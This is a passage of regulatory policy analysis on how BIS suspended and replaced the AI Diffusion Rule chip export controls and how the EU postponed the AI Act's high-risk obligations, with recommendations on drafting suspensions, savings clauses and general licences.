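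If BIS had suspended the Diffusion Rule this way, section 744.23 would have returned to its 2024 wording and the loophole for Chinese subsidiaries could not have opened. But a full suspension would also have removed the licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips, both of which BIS later chose to keep. It would probably also have left the foundry rule referring to a paragraph that no longer existed in that form. To avoid these problems, BIS would have needed to list exceptions to the suspension.

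### Drafting tools

An agency can repeal and replace a rule in a single document. When BIS did this on 19 November 2026, the worldwide licence requirement ended and the new requirement for Malaysia and four other countries began on the same day. However, this delays the repeal until the replacement is ready. BIS had a separate repeal under White House review in February 2026, and exporters waited another nine months for the combined rule. An agency without a replacement should probably suspend the rule for a fixed period before repealing it.

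A suspension needs an end date and a statement of what happens then. The affiliates rule was due to return automatically, which suits an agency that is still negotiating. An agency that has already decided to repeal a rule could instead let it lapse unless renewed, though for most agencies that amounts to a repeal and requires public comment.

If part of a rule is to survive, the agency can list the surviving provisions by section number. The list is easy to check, but the drafter may forget something. Alternatively, a general clause can preserve every requirement that applied before a certain date. This covers any omissions, but readers have to look up the old text. The two work best together. Without either, doubt about what still applies can last a long time. In November 2026, Morrison Foerster still described BIS as having "restored" the older licence requirements for China and two other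 groups of countries, although BIS had never said it was dropping them.

A savings clause settles how a rule change affects things that people have already done or started. BIS's November rule has a 30-day savings clause for some shipments that were already on their way. When an agency ends a non-enforcement policy, it can also promise not to pursue anyone who relied on the policy. Like the policy itself, that promise would bind only the agency.

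BIS has a better tool, the temporary general licence, which authorises a class of shipments for everyone for a limited time. It issued a narrow one when the affiliates rule took effect. A general licence in May 2025 for buyers with no Chinese parent would have made those sales lawful, and exporters would not have faced five years in which the sales could be reopened.

Transition relief gives people time to adjust, and it works much better with an end date. BIS's May 2026 guidance applies "until further notice", so an operator relying on it can't tell a lender how long it will last. The November rule's deadline of 17 February 2027 leaves little time, but data centre operators can plan around it.

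Withdrawn guidance needs a label. ACUS's *Public Availability of Inoperative Agency Guidance Documents* (2022), a recommendation adopted in 2021, sets out factors for deciding which withdrawn documents to keep online, and ways to label them, explain their significance and make them easier to find. The explanation matters most, because readers need to know whether the underlying law still applies. If the EEOC had kept its 2023 document on hiring software online, it could have added a short note at the top giving the withdrawal date and stating that Title VII still applies to such software and that no replacement exists.

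Agencies could treat press releases the same way. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted on 16 May that BIS had published an updated press release, which probably explains the two versions that GAO compared a year later. BIS could have dated the update and explained what had changed.

### The May 2025 announcement, redrafted

BIS could have avoided most of the trouble without publishing a rule at all, by announcing its policy in four sentences:

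> From 15 May 2025 until BIS publishes a further rule in the Federal Register, BIS will not enforce the licence requirements that the AI Diffusion Rule created. BIS will continue to enforce every licence requirement that applied on 12 January 2025, including any that the AI Diffusion Rule moved to another section. Exporters therefore still need a licence to send advanced chips of either band, or products containing them, to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country, wherever the company is located. The AI Diffusion Rule stays in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS repeals it.

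The date in the second sentence is the day before the Diffusion Rule took effect. In May 2025, BIS staff had all the information they needed to write this. BIS drew the same distinction between new and older requirements in its guidance a year later.

This wording would have answered the question of the distributor whose Malaysian customer was owned from Shenzhen. Nobody could have argued that direct sales to Shanghai had become legal. The members of BIS's advisory committee who wondered in June 2025 whether the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 still applied would have known that they did. The third sentence covers servers, which BIS did not address until June 2026. Some law firms described the rule as already revoked, and the last sentence would have corrected that error.

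Even with the redraft, exporters would not have known whether they could use the Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions, and the gap in the foundry rule would have remained. The redraft also doesn't settle how far US controls reached chips made abroad, or whether renting computing power to Chinese customers was legal. One or two more sentences could have dealt with each of these problems, at the risk of turning the press release into a regulation.

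Only a published rule or a general licence could have removed the risk of later penalties for sales to Malaysian-owned buyers.

### The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties

The European Union had a similar problem in 2025, when many companies were not ready for major AI rules that were approaching, and it changed the law. Under the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, systems classed as high-risk had to meet requirements on matters such as risk management from 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to have technical standards to follow, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

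The European Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, and lawmakers aimed to adopt it before the August deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which enacted the postponement, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, six days before the old duties would have begun. Lawmakers shortened the usual waiting period "to ensure legal certainty".

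The regulation uses most of the tools described above:

- It replaces the old date with two new ones. High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, have until 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028.
- It moves machinery out of the Act's main requirements and into separate machinery law, and orders the Commission to write matching requirements there by August 2028, expressly to avoid "a legal gap".
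- It gives dated relief to companies whose systems generate images, text or sound. If the system was on the market before 2 August 2026, they had until 2 December 2026 to start marking its output as artificial.
- It protects existing products. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, though providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

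The protection for existing products depends on when a company sold the first unit. If a company sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version after 2 December without meeting the new requirements. A rival that launches a similar product a week after that date must meet them all. The rule is clear, but it gives companies a reason to rush products out before the deadline.

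The provisions that lawmakers did not mention kept their original dates. The law firm Steptoe reminded clients that the bans on certain practices and the duties for general-purpose models still applied, and that most transparency duties would start on 2 August 2026. American exporters had no similar assurance in May 2025.

Legislation still left some uncertainty. For eight months, the law required companies to be ready by August 2026 while the Commission was asking lawmakers to change it. A company that stopped preparing in November 2025 was betting that Parliament and the member states would finish in time. If they had missed the date by a month, the duties would have applied without the standards, and regulators would have come under pressure to announce that they would not enforce the duties.

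Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objected that the EU had "only bought (itself) more time" and left in place demands on high-risk systems that she considers excessive. Leaving the demands unchanged does help companies that need legal certainty, since any work they have already done still counts. But the reason for the delay remains. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so if most are still missing in late 2027, companies will again have to guess whether lawmakers will move the deadline.
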